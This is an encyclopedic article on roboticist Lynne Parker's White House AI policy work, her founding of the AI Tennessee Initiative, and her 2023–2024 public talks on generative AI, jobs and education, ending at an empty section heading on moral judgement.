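# Lynne Parker's AI Tennessee Initiative and her public commentary on generative AI, 2022–2024

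## Parker's federal work and her view of regulation when she left in 2022

Lynne Parker is an American roboticist who helped write United States policy on artificial intelligence under three presidents. From August 2018 to August 2022 she worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates research across the government. She then returned to the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to found and direct the AI Tennessee Initiative, a statewide programme of AI research, education and partnerships. Over the next two years she spoke publicly about how AI would affect jobs and schools, and advised the US Senate on how the government should manage its own use of AI.

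Parker researched robots that work in teams, intended for jobs such as cleaning up after a nuclear disaster, waxing warehouse floors and pulling barnacles off a ship, according to WNKY's *Biden's AI czar focuses on societal risks, preventing harm*. She earned a doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a research group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and joined the Tennessee faculty in 2002, according to *Dr. Lynne E. Parker*, her biography at the think tank CNAS. In 2015 and 2016 she ran the National Science Foundation division that funds research on intelligent systems. While there she co-led work on the first federal strategic plan for AI research, as she recalled in an interview with Federal News Network, and she helped update it in 2019.

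At OSTP, Parker was assistant director for AI, then deputy chief technology officer of the United States, and from January 2021 also the first director of the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO). She remained a Tennessee professor throughout. An OSTP spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step down* said the university had lent her to the White House for four years under a law that allows such exchanges. She returned to OSTP in January 2025 as principal deputy director and left again later that year, according to MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*.

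### The policies she helped to make

President Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019 by signing an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019). An executive order directs federal agencies but does not itself create new law for companies. The text held by The American Presidency Project sets agencies six objectives, starting with sustained investment in research and better access to federal data, models and computing. Trump also instructed the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies' spending and rule-making, to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI in the private sector.

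Parker described that guidance publicly a year before it came out, saying it would promote public trust and help agencies regulate the use of AI, as Edwards (2019) reported in *White House OSTP Official Lynne Parker on Upcoming AI Memo*. Much of what she said about regulation in 2022 follows the same reasoning as that guidance.

In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020), the budget office's director, asked every executive agency, including the independent regulators, to list the statutes under which it could regulate AI, and to consider a new rule only after concluding that federal regulation was necessary. An agency was to begin by naming the problem and checking whether existing rules dealt with it. It would then weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives, and compare the risk of an AI system with the risk of whatever the system would replace.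 Agencies were to respond more strongly to higher risks. For a low-risk use, an agency might require some disclosure, educate consumers or do nothing. For a high-risk use, it should consider the effect on individuals, whether back-up systems exist, and how anyone would detect and correct an error.

Vought leaned towards regulatory restraint, writing that agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard. He also asked them, where practical, to use consistent methods to assess the risks of similar AI functions across sectors. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* described the guidance as reasoned and its scope as reasonable, but cited "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation.

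Congress wrote much of this programme into law through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, enacted on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter (2020) gives the initiative four purposes: to keep the US ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate civilian, defence and intelligence research. A committee of agencies must write a strategic plan, update it at least every three years and propose a joint budget. A separate committee of outside experts advises the president. The initiative expires at the start of 2031, ten years after the Act took effect.

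The White House announced the NAIIO in January 2021 as the "central hub" for federal AI research and policymaking, charged with overseeing the national strategy. Its statutory duties are more modest. The director supports the two committees, acts as the government's point of contact on AI, holds regular public outreach and helps agencies get access to the technology and expertise that the initiative produces. None of these duties allows the director to write rules for companies, inspect products or impose fines. As director, Parker could bring regulators together, and her later remarks assumed that the power to regulate lay with the agencies.

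### What she said in October 2022

In early October 2022, about six weeks after Parker's departure, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, lists its five principles: safe and effective systems; freedom from algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback. The last means, roughly, that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and reach a person who can fix mistakes. According to OSTP's *About This Document* page, the Blueprint is a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and does not bind the public or federal agencies.

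Parker commented on the White House's set of principles on 6 October, at a conference held by the trade publication Nextgov. According to MeriTalk, she said that "even though it doesn't have any teeth," it suggested approaches for industry and government to pursue. She expected a "ripple effect" from the White House's bully pulpit, with companies and agencies adopting practices because a prominent office had recommended them. Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, quickly treated the principles as instructions that people could act on. But his organisation also published proposals for how the White House could put them into effect, which suggests that it did not expect persuasion alone to be enough.

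For rules with legal force, Parker looked to the existing regulators:

- AI uses differ too much for a single scheme. An overarching approach that "tries to treat all AI the same" would not work, she said.
- American regulation already runs through agencies with authority over particular fields, so those agencies should consider, use by use, what regulation their own field needs.

Under sector-specific regulation, the Food and Drug Administration would judge software that reads medical scans and transport regulators would judge self-driving cars, each against the harms it already knows how to measure. The approach is appealing partly because these agencies have expertise and partly because an agency that already has the authority can begin without waiting for Congress. Parker called it the easiest and most appropriate way to regulate.

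At the same event, she said agencies needed guidelines on how to buy AI, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Agencies Need ‘How to Buy AI’ Guidelines, Former Official Says* (2022). The article put recorded federal purchases of AI and machine learning at $1.4 billion for fiscal 2022. Governments can also use purchasing terms to influence how companies build their products without passing a law.

### What she had said about Europe a year earlier

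Eleven months earlier, Parker had seemed to want something quite different. In November 2021, when she was still director of the NAIIO, *Fortune* covered her appearance at its conference in Boston under the headline *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation* (Reilly, 2021). The article supports a weaker claim than its headline.

When asked whether the US should have a vision for AI regulation similar to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, Parker "said it's a must", according to Reilly, though the phrase is his. In the passage he quotes, she said that a patchwork of regulatory approaches does not help innovation, that the right regulation can encourage it by giving people reason to trust the technology, and that democracies should work out their rules together. She then called the EU's AI Act "a very good comprehensive approach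 that the U.S. should consider", which stops short of saying the US should copy it. *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities*, a report by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), also describes her explaining how the US could follow the EU, but its quotations all appear in Reilly's article, so it adds little independent evidence.

The Act was then a draft, which the European Commission had proposed that April. Although it is a single law for all sectors, it bans a few uses of AI, places strict requirements on those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most of the rest alone. Parker made a similar argument in Boston. She pointed out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective.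 An AI system that puts nobody's life or civil rights at risk might likewise need no deep explanation.

So Parker's objection in October 2022, that no scheme can treat all AI alike, does not count against the European law she had praised. Both times, she wanted a rule's strictness to depend on how the AI was used and what could go wrong. She also recommended a risk-based approach to policy on the responsible use of AI in a conversation with Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, according to the summary in Scale Events' *The Future of AI in America* (2022). The company Scale AI posted the conversation two weeks after the Nextgov event. The transatlantic gap was also narrower than the contrast between "comprehensive" and "sector-specific" suggests. An interviewee in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* called talk of a divide exaggerated, since both sides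 wanted to prevent high-risk harms.

A risk-based approach determines how strict a rule should be, but not who should write it. The EU wrote one statute with one set of risk classes, while Parker's 2022 proposal would let a dozen or more agencies each decide for themselves. If they decided differently, they would create the kind of patchwork she had warned about in Boston. Vought had tried to prevent such a patchwork by requesting consistent risk assessment across sectors, but his memorandum could only encourage it.

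Bans are harder to handle sector by sector. In *Will a New Regulation on AI Help Tame the Machine*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the institute's Sarah Myers West wanted lawmakers to be able to ban uses such as biometric surveillance in public spaces outright, as the EU was about to do. Police forces, shops and stadiums can all run such a system, and no single American sector regulator oversees all of them.

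On balance, the two statements are consistent on risk but differ on institutions. Parker probably did not change her mind between them. The agency-led approach dates back at least to her 2019 comments, and her Boston remarks most likely expressed interest in a European model while she was an official in a government seeking common ground with its allies.

### The difficulty with AI that belongs to no sector

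Parker made all these statements before the wide use of generative AI, which would become the subject of most of her public commentary. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other media from patterns learned in training data. A large language model (LLM) is trained on vast amounts of text to produce and process language. Few people outside the field had used either until OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM, on 30 November 2022. Parker had left the White House three months earlier and spoken at the Nextgov event eight weeks earlier.

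LLMs are hard to regulate sector by sector because the same model may draft a landlord's letter, summarise a patient's notes and help a pupil with homework. A health regulator can regulate the hospital and a housing regulator the landlord, but neither has obvious authority over the company that trained the model, and a fault in the model affects every product built on it. Vought's guidance had not dealt with this problem. It covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to perform specialised or domain-specific tasks, and he conceded that existing law could be unclear about who is responsible for a decision made by AI.

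Miriam Vogel, who chaired the advisory committee that Congress had created in the 2020 Act, described a related gap in the podcast *How is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) shaping our human experience?*. AI crosses borders freely, she said, "and yet our laws are generally domain specific and jurisdiction specific". She also thought there was much to learn from how governments had handled aircraft, cars and computers, and she was not arguing for a single AI regulator. Her point applies more strongly to a general-purpose model, because it can be used across domains as easily as across borders.

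Parker did not answer this directly in her October remarks, as MeriTalk reported them, but her argument implies that harm comes from how a system is used, and that the agency that knows the field is best placed to judge that use. She returned to this idea in written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, observing that the government's own uses of AI, from sorting paperwork to predicting the paths of hurricanes, "do not all raise the same level of concern" (Parker, 2023). According to FedScoop's *Artificial Intelligence in Government Act* page, she also came to see an acute need for a central coordinating body because agencies' missions vary so much. Such a body could keep agencies from studying the same model separately, but it could not give any of them a power over the model's developer that Congress had not granted.

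Congress has so far stayed closer to Parker's 2022 view of regulation than to the European law. In December 2024, a House task force on AI published a report with chapters on fields such as healthcare, education and small business. Its seven principles include affirming a regulatory structure and taking an incremental approach, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). As of 2026, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, according to IA Magazine's *4 Practical Steps for Effective AI Governance*. Federal officials are now worried about a patchwork of state laws. Recent executive orders have included attempts to limit these laws, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

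## The AI Tennessee Initiative from 2022 to today

Parker started at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, on 6 September 2022, as associate vice chancellor and director of the new AI Tennessee Initiative. The university wanted more funded research, more students working with AI and a leading position in the field, according to Smith (2022), in *White House, UT alum returns to Rocky Top*. Parker had the broader goal of making the whole state a leader in the "data-intensive knowledge economy", which roughly means industries that make their money from data and expertise. Neither the university nor Parker set a numerical target, so success is hard to judge.

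In an interview for Tennessee Tech's *Alumni Q&A* (2023), Parker said Tennessee had "a lot of pockets of excellence across the state" in AI but had lacked a big-picture view of where people could work together and where to invest. AI teaching was also spread across the state. *New Academic Program* (2024), from the Tennessee Higher Education Commission, the state body that reviews proposed degrees, reports that three public universities let students specialise in AI within computer science or data science, and that at least seven other institutions taught courses in it. A director at one campus had no authority over the others or over a federal laboratory such as Oak Ridge, so the initiative, like Parker's White House office, would have to work mostly by bringing people together.

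Parker's October 2023 slides, *Accelerating AI's Positive Impact through Transdisciplinary & Regional Research Collaboration*, grouped the initiative's work under five pillars: research, education, infrastructure, partnerships, and outreach and engagement. Outreach included visits to other campuses. In September 2023, she gave a talk at East Tennessee State University, *The AI Tennessee Initiative*, to start a conversation about how that university could contribute and benefit. She named manufacturing, agriculture and forestry, health, transport and scientific research as the fields where AI could help most.

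### Computing, hiring and courses

The initiative's most concrete early achievement was a set of new computers. In spring 2023 it began assessing what campus researchers needed, and on 17 May it held a symposium where they presented work on topics such as Alzheimer's care, healthcare claims and the stability of machining. The university then spent $1 million on eight Dell servers, each with four Nvidia H100 chips, Nvidia's latest processor at the time for training and running AI models. Parker expected the servers to be available that October. Their 32 chips can support a good deal of academic research, but developers of the largest language models were already using thousands.

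The university also committed money over five years to hire professors in seven "clusters", groups drawn from several disciplines to work on a shared problem. Six had an AI component, by Parker's account:

- foundational AI
- AI that builds in scientific and mathematical knowledge, for engineering
- automated transport and smart infrastructure
- agriculture and forestry suited to a changing climate
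- genomics and data science for food security
- health and the environment, including how genes and surroundings combine to cause disease

Professors already on campus led the hiring. Parker did not give the total cost or the number of positions, and the university does not appear to have published how many AI researchers it recruited this way.

The university created three introductory courses for students, with no prerequisites. AI 101 began in autumn 2023 and taught machine learning with "no-code" tools, which let people build simple models without programming. It also covered ethics, data, robotics and how to evaluate an AI product. AI 401 introduced some programming and more technical tools, and AI 501 added a focus on research. Parker scheduled both for spring 2024, and AI 401 did start that term, according to *Lynne Parker plans to level up Tennessee's approach to artificial intelligence*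 (Biefeldt, 2024). The College of Emerging and Collaborative Studies, which the university had opened in July 2023, taught the courses with professors from several departments, so they were not the initiative's work alone.

Parker's slides also listed two much larger projects under the initiative's name, both funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). One was an $18 million centre at the university for designing new materials, including quantum materials and materials for extreme environments, and the other was TEAM TN, a $1 million statewide coalition on the future of transport. Both fitted her theme, since the materials centre planned to develop AI tools and the coalition connected organisations across Tennessee. But the slides presented them as examples of AI advancing other research, and their $19 million should not be counted as the initiative's own spending or fundraising. TEAM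 TN announced a partnership with AI Tennessee only in November 2025 (Ballard, 2025, *TEAM TN announces new partnership with AI Tennessee*), which suggests that the two had been separate until then.

### The Applied AI degree

In February 2024, Parker hoped that a degree in Applied AI would open that autumn. She told a business audience that students could add it to any subject; a marketing student, for example, might learn how AI could streamline marketing. The proposal that reached the state described a freestanding bachelor's degree of 120 credit hours. Students would take 27 hours of core courses, at least 15 hours of advanced electives in a field of their choice, and 6 to 12 hours of research, service or internships.

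The university's trustees approved the Applied AI degree at a meeting that ended on 1 March 2024. On 16 May, the Tennessee Higher Education Commission considered a recommendation to approve it, with a start date of 1 August. The degree very probably opened on time, because Parker told a state meeting about the "new Applied AI degree" on 6 August, and the college did not list Applied AI among the degrees it planned to add in autumn 2025. The university has since extended the subject to postgraduates. Its accreditor responded to a proposed graduate certificate in August 2025, according to the University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *SACSCOC Response* (2025), filed under "New Program Approval".

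The university expected the degree to enroll 15 students in 2024–25 and 50 by 2028–29. The first ten students would graduate in 2027–28. Tuition would bring in about $48,000 in the first year, against costs of about $266,000, and would not cover annual costs until the fourth year.

The evidence of demand was mixed. The number of Tennessee job advertisements for AI skills had grown by about 40% a year since 2019, according to a study the university commissioned, and an outside reviewer from the University of Texas at Austin "wholeheartedly" recommended the degree. The student survey was weaker evidence, because only 536 of the 3,716 engineering undergraduates who were sent it replied, and 178 said they would have been extremely interested. People who care about AI were probably more likely to reply, and the survey left out students in business, agriculture and the humanities, whom an interdisciplinary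 degree most needed to attract.

The university does not appear to have published enrolment figures for the Applied AI degree or AI 101, though it must be counting Applied AI students because the state requires a performance review in each of the degree's first five years. The closest figures, in *UTK College of Emerging and Collaborative Studies skyrockets in admission and interest* (Biefeldt, 2025), cover the whole college, which also teaches data science and cybersecurity. In 2024–25, 757 students took at least one of its courses, 56 were majoring in its subjects and 83 were working towards a minor or certificate. These numbers are compatible with the forecast of 15 Applied AI students but do not confirm it. The college's dean expected 2,000 students and 600 majors after the next round of new degrees.

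### Teaching the teachers

Parker also wanted to reach children before university. In March 2023, the university joined a campaign run by aiEDU, a non-profit that supplies AI lessons and scholarships for teachers. Parker and three colleagues from the College of Education planned to contact teachers over the summer through a regional science-education network, train them in the autumn on days school districts already set aside for professional learning, and have them pilot AI courses across the state in spring 2024. The pilots were planned for Title I schools, which receive federal money because many of their pupils come from low-income families.

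There seems to be no public report on whether the pilots ran, how many teachers took part or what the pupils learned. The pilots may have gone ahead, since schools often try out lessons without writing them up. But the plan appealed mainly because it would reach pupils whom AI might otherwise leave behind, and without a list of the schools involved, nobody outside the project can tell whether it did.

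The initiative's later work with schools is easier to trace. In 2026, it supported pupils entering the Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition. Teknovation reported that 34 elementary pupils and two teachers at Alcoa City Schools, south of Knoxville, submitted projects, including ideas for smarter traffic signals and for dealing with goose droppings in local ponds. A team from Alcoa Intermediate School became a state champion and went on to the national event in Washington, according to the Knoxville Daily Sun's *Elementary students win national AI competition* (2026). This was a success for those children, but competitions tend to attract keen schools, and Parker's pilots were supposed to reach poorer ones.

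### Parker and state policy

On economic policy, Parker advised building on what Tennessee already did well. In February 2024, she singled out manufacturing and transport, where she thought the state risked "losing our competitive edge" if it did not develop AI. That May, Governor Bill Lee signed a law creating a 24-member Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council. He appointed Parker to it, according to her ETEC biography, *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D*. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council Act* called for the council to write an action plan to help Tennesseans "capture the full economic benefit" of AI and to use AI responsibly to make state and local government more efficient.

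At the first meeting, in August 2024, Parker gave an overview of AI and became chair of the Outcomes subcommittee, which was to identify the benefits and risks of AI for the state. She narrowed this task to uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to state government rather than private business, as she explained in slides for the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council Meeting* (2024). The focus on uses matches the view of risk she had taken in Washington.

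In November she asked the council to have every state department list the AI it was using. An executive order from December 2020, when Parker was at OSTP, already required federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI use cases each year. Her subcommittee would first help write guidance so that departments reported in the same way, and the departments would submit their lists by about 3 March 2025. The council agreed to pursue the idea.

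Parker left before the exercise was finished. She missed the council's meeting in January 2025, the month she returned to the White House, and her vice-chair reported in her place. The departments sent in their lists of AI uses, according to the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *Status Report to the General Assembly* (2025). The council expanded the exercise to include uses that departments were developing or wanted, and will repeat it every year. One department already used AI to find policy information for decisions about medical eligibility. Another wanted help spotting forged documents in licence applications. The legislature deserves some of the credit, since its Act required a report on state uses of AI anyway, but Parker's subcommittee proposed the method.

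The initiative's research also influenced the council. Maroulas, then Parker's deputy, briefed the subcommittee on labour and the economy, which drew on the Boston Consulting Group study of Tennessee jobs that the university had commissioned.

In November 2025 the state released the council's first action plan, a roadmap for AI in government, education and industry, as announced in the State of Tennessee's *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (2025). Parker was no longer a member by then. A week earlier, she appeared as a guest at the meeting where the plan was up for a vote and explained the federal government's AI Action Plan, according to the agenda for the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *Public Meeting* (2025).

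Tennessee passed two notable AI laws while Parker was running the initiative. The ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices against unauthorised commercial use, including AI imitations, and a second law required universities and local school boards to adopt policies on AI in teaching, according to MultiState's *Tennessee AI Policy Overview*. Parker does not appear to have commented publicly on either. She missed the council meeting that discussed the ELVIS Act and did not sit on the council's policy subcommittee. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the state's approach as "surgical, not sweeping". In 2022 Parker similarly preferred rules tailored to particular uses, but that is not evidence that she shaped the laws.

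### The initiative after Parker

Parker retired from the university in 2024. Vasileios Maroulas, a mathematics professor who specialises in computational statistics, succeeded her that September. In *A conversation with Vasileios Maroulas on Tennessee's AI future*, an interview with Turner (2026), he recalled taking over as she retired and moved to the White House. She had retired several months before the move, since the council's minutes already gave her an emeritus title in August 2024.

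Under Maroulas, the initiative has worked more with companies. In March 2025 it launched AI TechX, a consortium whose members include Google, IBM, Cisco and Volkswagen. Companies bring problems for university researchers to work on, and start-ups meet large firms that might advise them, invest in them or buy them. The initiative also offers mid-career training. Maroulas said no single curriculum could serve every industry, so his team asks a company where it has trouble with data and plans the training around that.

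He has also pursued the statewide cooperation Parker wanted. When the federal government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, he and leaders from a community college and several other universities responded with *Integrating AI Tennessee into the National AI Action Plan* (Maroulas, Ashford and colleagues, 2025). The campuses still develop their own programmes. Tennessee Tech has announced a bachelor's degree in AI for students who want to "build it, code it", and a representative quoted by Tennessee Firefly stressed that it was not an applied AI degree. Since the two degrees suit different students, this looks more like a useful division of labour than the scattered effort Parker had complained about.

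The university does not appear to publish a budget or staff count for AI Tennessee, so attendance at its first summit is the best public indication of its reach. The organisers planned the event for 28 and 29 January 2026 in Nashville, with speakers from state government, Oak Ridge, the chipmaker AMD and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Biefeldt (2026), in *Inaugural AI Tennessee Summit has been postponed due to weather concerns*. A winter storm delayed it until late March, when about 600 people came, by Maroulas's count. The initiative remains a university programme, and the 2024 schools law requires schools to have a policy on AI but does not require them to use it. Turner (2026), in *AI Tennessee Summit's main takeway*, therefore overstates the initiative's power in writing that it had become a "statewide mandate to adopt AI".

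Parker, who had left the White House again by then, gave the keynote. She argued that the winners of the AI race would be those who learned to use AI well rather than those who built the biggest systems, and that Tennessee was "uniquely positioned to win" because its institutions worked together. She said that most AI pilots fail because of how organisations work, and that the fastest adopters will be those with the most trust, not the least governance. She asked companies to redesign their work around AI, government to lead by example in public services, and policymakers to create good conditions for innovation.

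Only about a fifth of the local government officials who answered the advisory council's survey in early 2025 said their organisation used AI. Of those whose organisations did not, 27% expected never to use it. The survey is a rough guide, because the council aimed it at about 2,500 people and fewer than 250 replied, judging by its percentages. Asked what would help them, 73% said training and 59% said money.

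## What Parker told the public about generative AI, jobs and schools in 2023 and 2024

While building up the initiative, Parker was also explaining generative AI to people new to it. Her first long comment came in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics for general readers, had asked her and four other researchers how large language models would affect artists and knowledge workers.

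Parker wrote that new generative AI tools were making creative and knowledge work "accessible to all". She said a novice could, within minutes, illustrate a presentation, draft a marketing pitch or generate computer code of the quality people usually expect from experts. Users wrote a prompt, looked at the result and revised the prompt until the result was right, a process she called a new, simpler kind of human creativity. As an example, she cited the winner of a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair, who had used an AI tool.

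She also warned that people might lose skills they would still need, especially writing, and said schools and universities should therefore set and enforce rules for using the tools. Another concern was that nobody had settled whether developers could fairly train models on copyrighted work. She noted that human artists also draw on others' work, but she did not say which side should win the lawsuits then under way.

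Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, writing in the same article, was at least as impressed by the technology but much more pessimistic about its effects. He expected more jobs to disappear, creative people with "human-only skills" to become richer but fewer, and the owners of the technology to become "the new mega-rich". He expected some human work to survive because audiences care who does it, as they do with chess. Illustrators lack this protection because most readers don't care who drew an article's illustrations.

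Parker mainly discussed who would be able to make things, and her article did not cover pay. Toyama discussed who could earn a living from making them. Both could be right, because if anyone can produce a decent illustration in minutes, fewer people will pay an illustrator.

### ChatGPT in university courses

By July 2023, Parker was emphasizing the tools' mistakes more. She told Smith (2023), in *ChatGPT revolutionizes education with advanced AI technology*, that ChatGPT was "quite likely to just very confidently spit out incorrect information". Smith had asked it about well-known Knoxville journalists, and it dated the start of some careers to before the journalists were born. This weakens Parker's January argument a little, because a novice who uses ChatGPT to do an expert's work is the person least able to spot errors in that work.

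The university had just published guidelines that let each instructor choose one of three approaches:

- encourage AI in assignments generally, provided students disclose it
- encourage it in specific assignments only, again with disclosure
- discourage it and not permit it in the course

These were the kind of rules Parker had asked for in January, but they dealt with honesty better than with learning, because a student could disclose that ChatGPT drafted an essay and still get no practice writing one. The rules were also likely to be hard to enforce. Daniel Acuña of the University of Colorado Boulder, another contributor to The Conversation, wrote that plagiarism detectors were far behind at spotting paraphrased text, and he suspected that ChatGPT might be paraphrasing its training data.

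John Tolsma, who runs a Knoxville education company, suggested an exercise to Smith that uses ChatGPT's errors. ChatGPT writes a paper on a historical figure, and students find sources and check its facts. This would teach research skills, but not the writing skills Parker was worried about.

### The 500,000 Tennessee jobs

In East Tennessee, Parker spoke to the Rotary Club of Farragut in November 2023, a business group in Knoxville in February 2024, a symposium at Roane State Community College in March, and educators and employers in Jonesborough in August. She said in Farragut that AI was expected to augment or replace over 500,000 jobs in Tennessee, according to KnoxTNToday. She repeated the figure in Jonesborough, according to Trexler (2024), in *Artificial intelligence pervasive, here to stay, speaker tells educators, employers*.

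The number appears on a Boston Consulting Group slide that Parker included in her October 2023 presentation. According to the slide's footnote, the figure measures "exposure", which reflects the technical capacity to make human labour more efficient and does not distinguish augmenting that labour from displacing it. The footnote credits research by OpenAI, the non-profit OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

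That research, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged thousands of tasks from a federal database of occupations. The main measure gave half weight to tasks that would need additional software. On that measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in those with more than half exposed.

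The consultants' slides do not show how they got from this research to 500,000 jobs, but they probably applied a national rate to the whole state. Another slide puts the share of roles exposed to LLMs at 17%. Half a million is 17% of about 2.9 million, a plausible number of jobs for a state of roughly seven million people. The eight industries the consultants examined employed only about 1.5 million Tennesseans, and 17% of that is about 256,000. Since 17% is close to the 19% in *GPTs are GPTs*, the consultants were probably counting people in jobs where AI could speed up at least half the tasks.

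The total depends heavily on what counts as AI. Counting only LLMs without extra software, the human raters put 3% of US workers above the halfway mark, which would be about 90,000 Tennessee jobs on the same base. When Eloundou and colleagues also counted other generative models and complementary technologies, the share rose to as much as 49%, or about 1.4 million jobs. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives a range of 1.8% to just over 46% of jobs.

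"Expected" was also too strong a word. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt the technology, and an employer may leave an exposed job unchanged. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not do the jobs they were judging. Half a million is a reasonable rough estimate of how many Tennesseans had jobs that AI could change substantially, but Parker's audiences could easily have mistaken it for a forecast of job losses.

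### The $1.8 trillion market and the 443 job advertisements

Parker also told the Rotarians that the AI market "in just the United States" would reach $1.8 trillion by 2030, according to farragutpress' *A local view on Artificial Intelligence before RCF*. This was a mistake, because the slide cites a report by the market research firm Grand View Research, whose $1,811.75 billion forecast was for the global market (Grand View Research, 2023). North America accounted for 36.8% of revenue in 2022. If that share held, the North American market would be worth about $670 billion in 2030, and the American market somewhat less.

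The error probably began with the consultants, because their copyright notice is on the slide that calls $1.8 trillion the US market, but it stayed in Parker's talks. In Jonesborough the figure became, in Trexler's words, a "national economic impact", which is a different quantity again. Market size measures what customers spend on AI, while economic impact would include what they gain or lose by using it.

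The consultants' evidence on hiring was more solid, though the numbers were small. Tennessee's AI job advertisements rose from 161 in 2019 to 443 in 2022, the 40% annual growth cited in the case for the Applied AI degree. The national total grew by 19% a year, from 24,034 to 40,058. Tennessee was catching up, but it still had only about 1.1% of the country's AI advertisements, compared with about 2% of its people. A few hundred vacancies could not employ many of the workers in half a million exposed jobs. The case for teaching AI widely had to depend on people using it in ordinary jobs, and Parker usually argued it that way, asking in her interview with Tennessee Tech, "In what jobs will you not use AI?"

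### Who takes the job

In Knoxville, Parker said people always asked her whether AI would replace their jobs. Biefeldt reported her answer as "No, but someone who knows how to leverage AI tools in the workforce will." In her slides, Parker credited a version of this idea to remarks by the economist Richard Baldwin at the 2023 World Economic Forum. She was less categorical in Farragut, where she said some job losses would happen and AI "may augment jobs or replace people", according to KnoxTNToday.

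The line is sensible advice for one worker, but as a forecast for a whole workforce it leaves out how much work there will be. Suppose AI lets each of ten bookkeepers do twice as much. If customers want no more bookkeeping than before, the employer needs only five bookkeepers, even if all ten have learned to use AI. The other five lose their jobs both to AI and to colleagues who use it. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, all ten can stay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes the same general point, that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how demand responds.

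They also provide some of the best evidence on what has happened since. They followed the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by their exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with about 6% overall.

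Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by dismissing more of them. That does not fit well with Parker's line, because a graduate who finds no vacancy has not obviously lost to someone with better AI skills. Perhaps older colleagues now use AI to do the work the graduate would have done, in which case Baldwin was almost literally right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell whether this happened, because they measured how much AI use is associated with each occupation, not which workers used it. They did find that young people's employment fell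 where users mostly handed tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complemented people's work.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called the AI explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and acknowledge that trends in more and less exposed occupations differed somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. When they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. But the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so higher rates are unlikely to explain all of it. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic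 policy institute.

The European evidence is mixed too:

- In manufacturing and services, euro-area firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, Banque de France (2026) found.
- French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years, according to Genre and Parpais.
- Studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, concluded the French Treasury in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).
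- The first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, though some employers used AI as a cover for other reasons, DG Trésor added.

Parker's forecast has held up reasonably well for experienced workers, but it was probably too reassuring for people starting out, whom her university was preparing for work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, a course in AI will help a student less than a first job would, and first jobs in occupations exposed to AI have become scarcer.

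In Jonesborough, Parker cited Goldman Sachs figures showing that technology had created 85% of US employment growth over 80 years and that 60% of today's workers were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. These figures are a good reason to doubt that work will run out soon, but they are less reassuring to a 23-year-old, since new occupations may take decades to appear and may employ different people. Parker partly conceded this when she told Trexler's audience that "the pace of change is fast".

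### Whether AI can replace moral judgement

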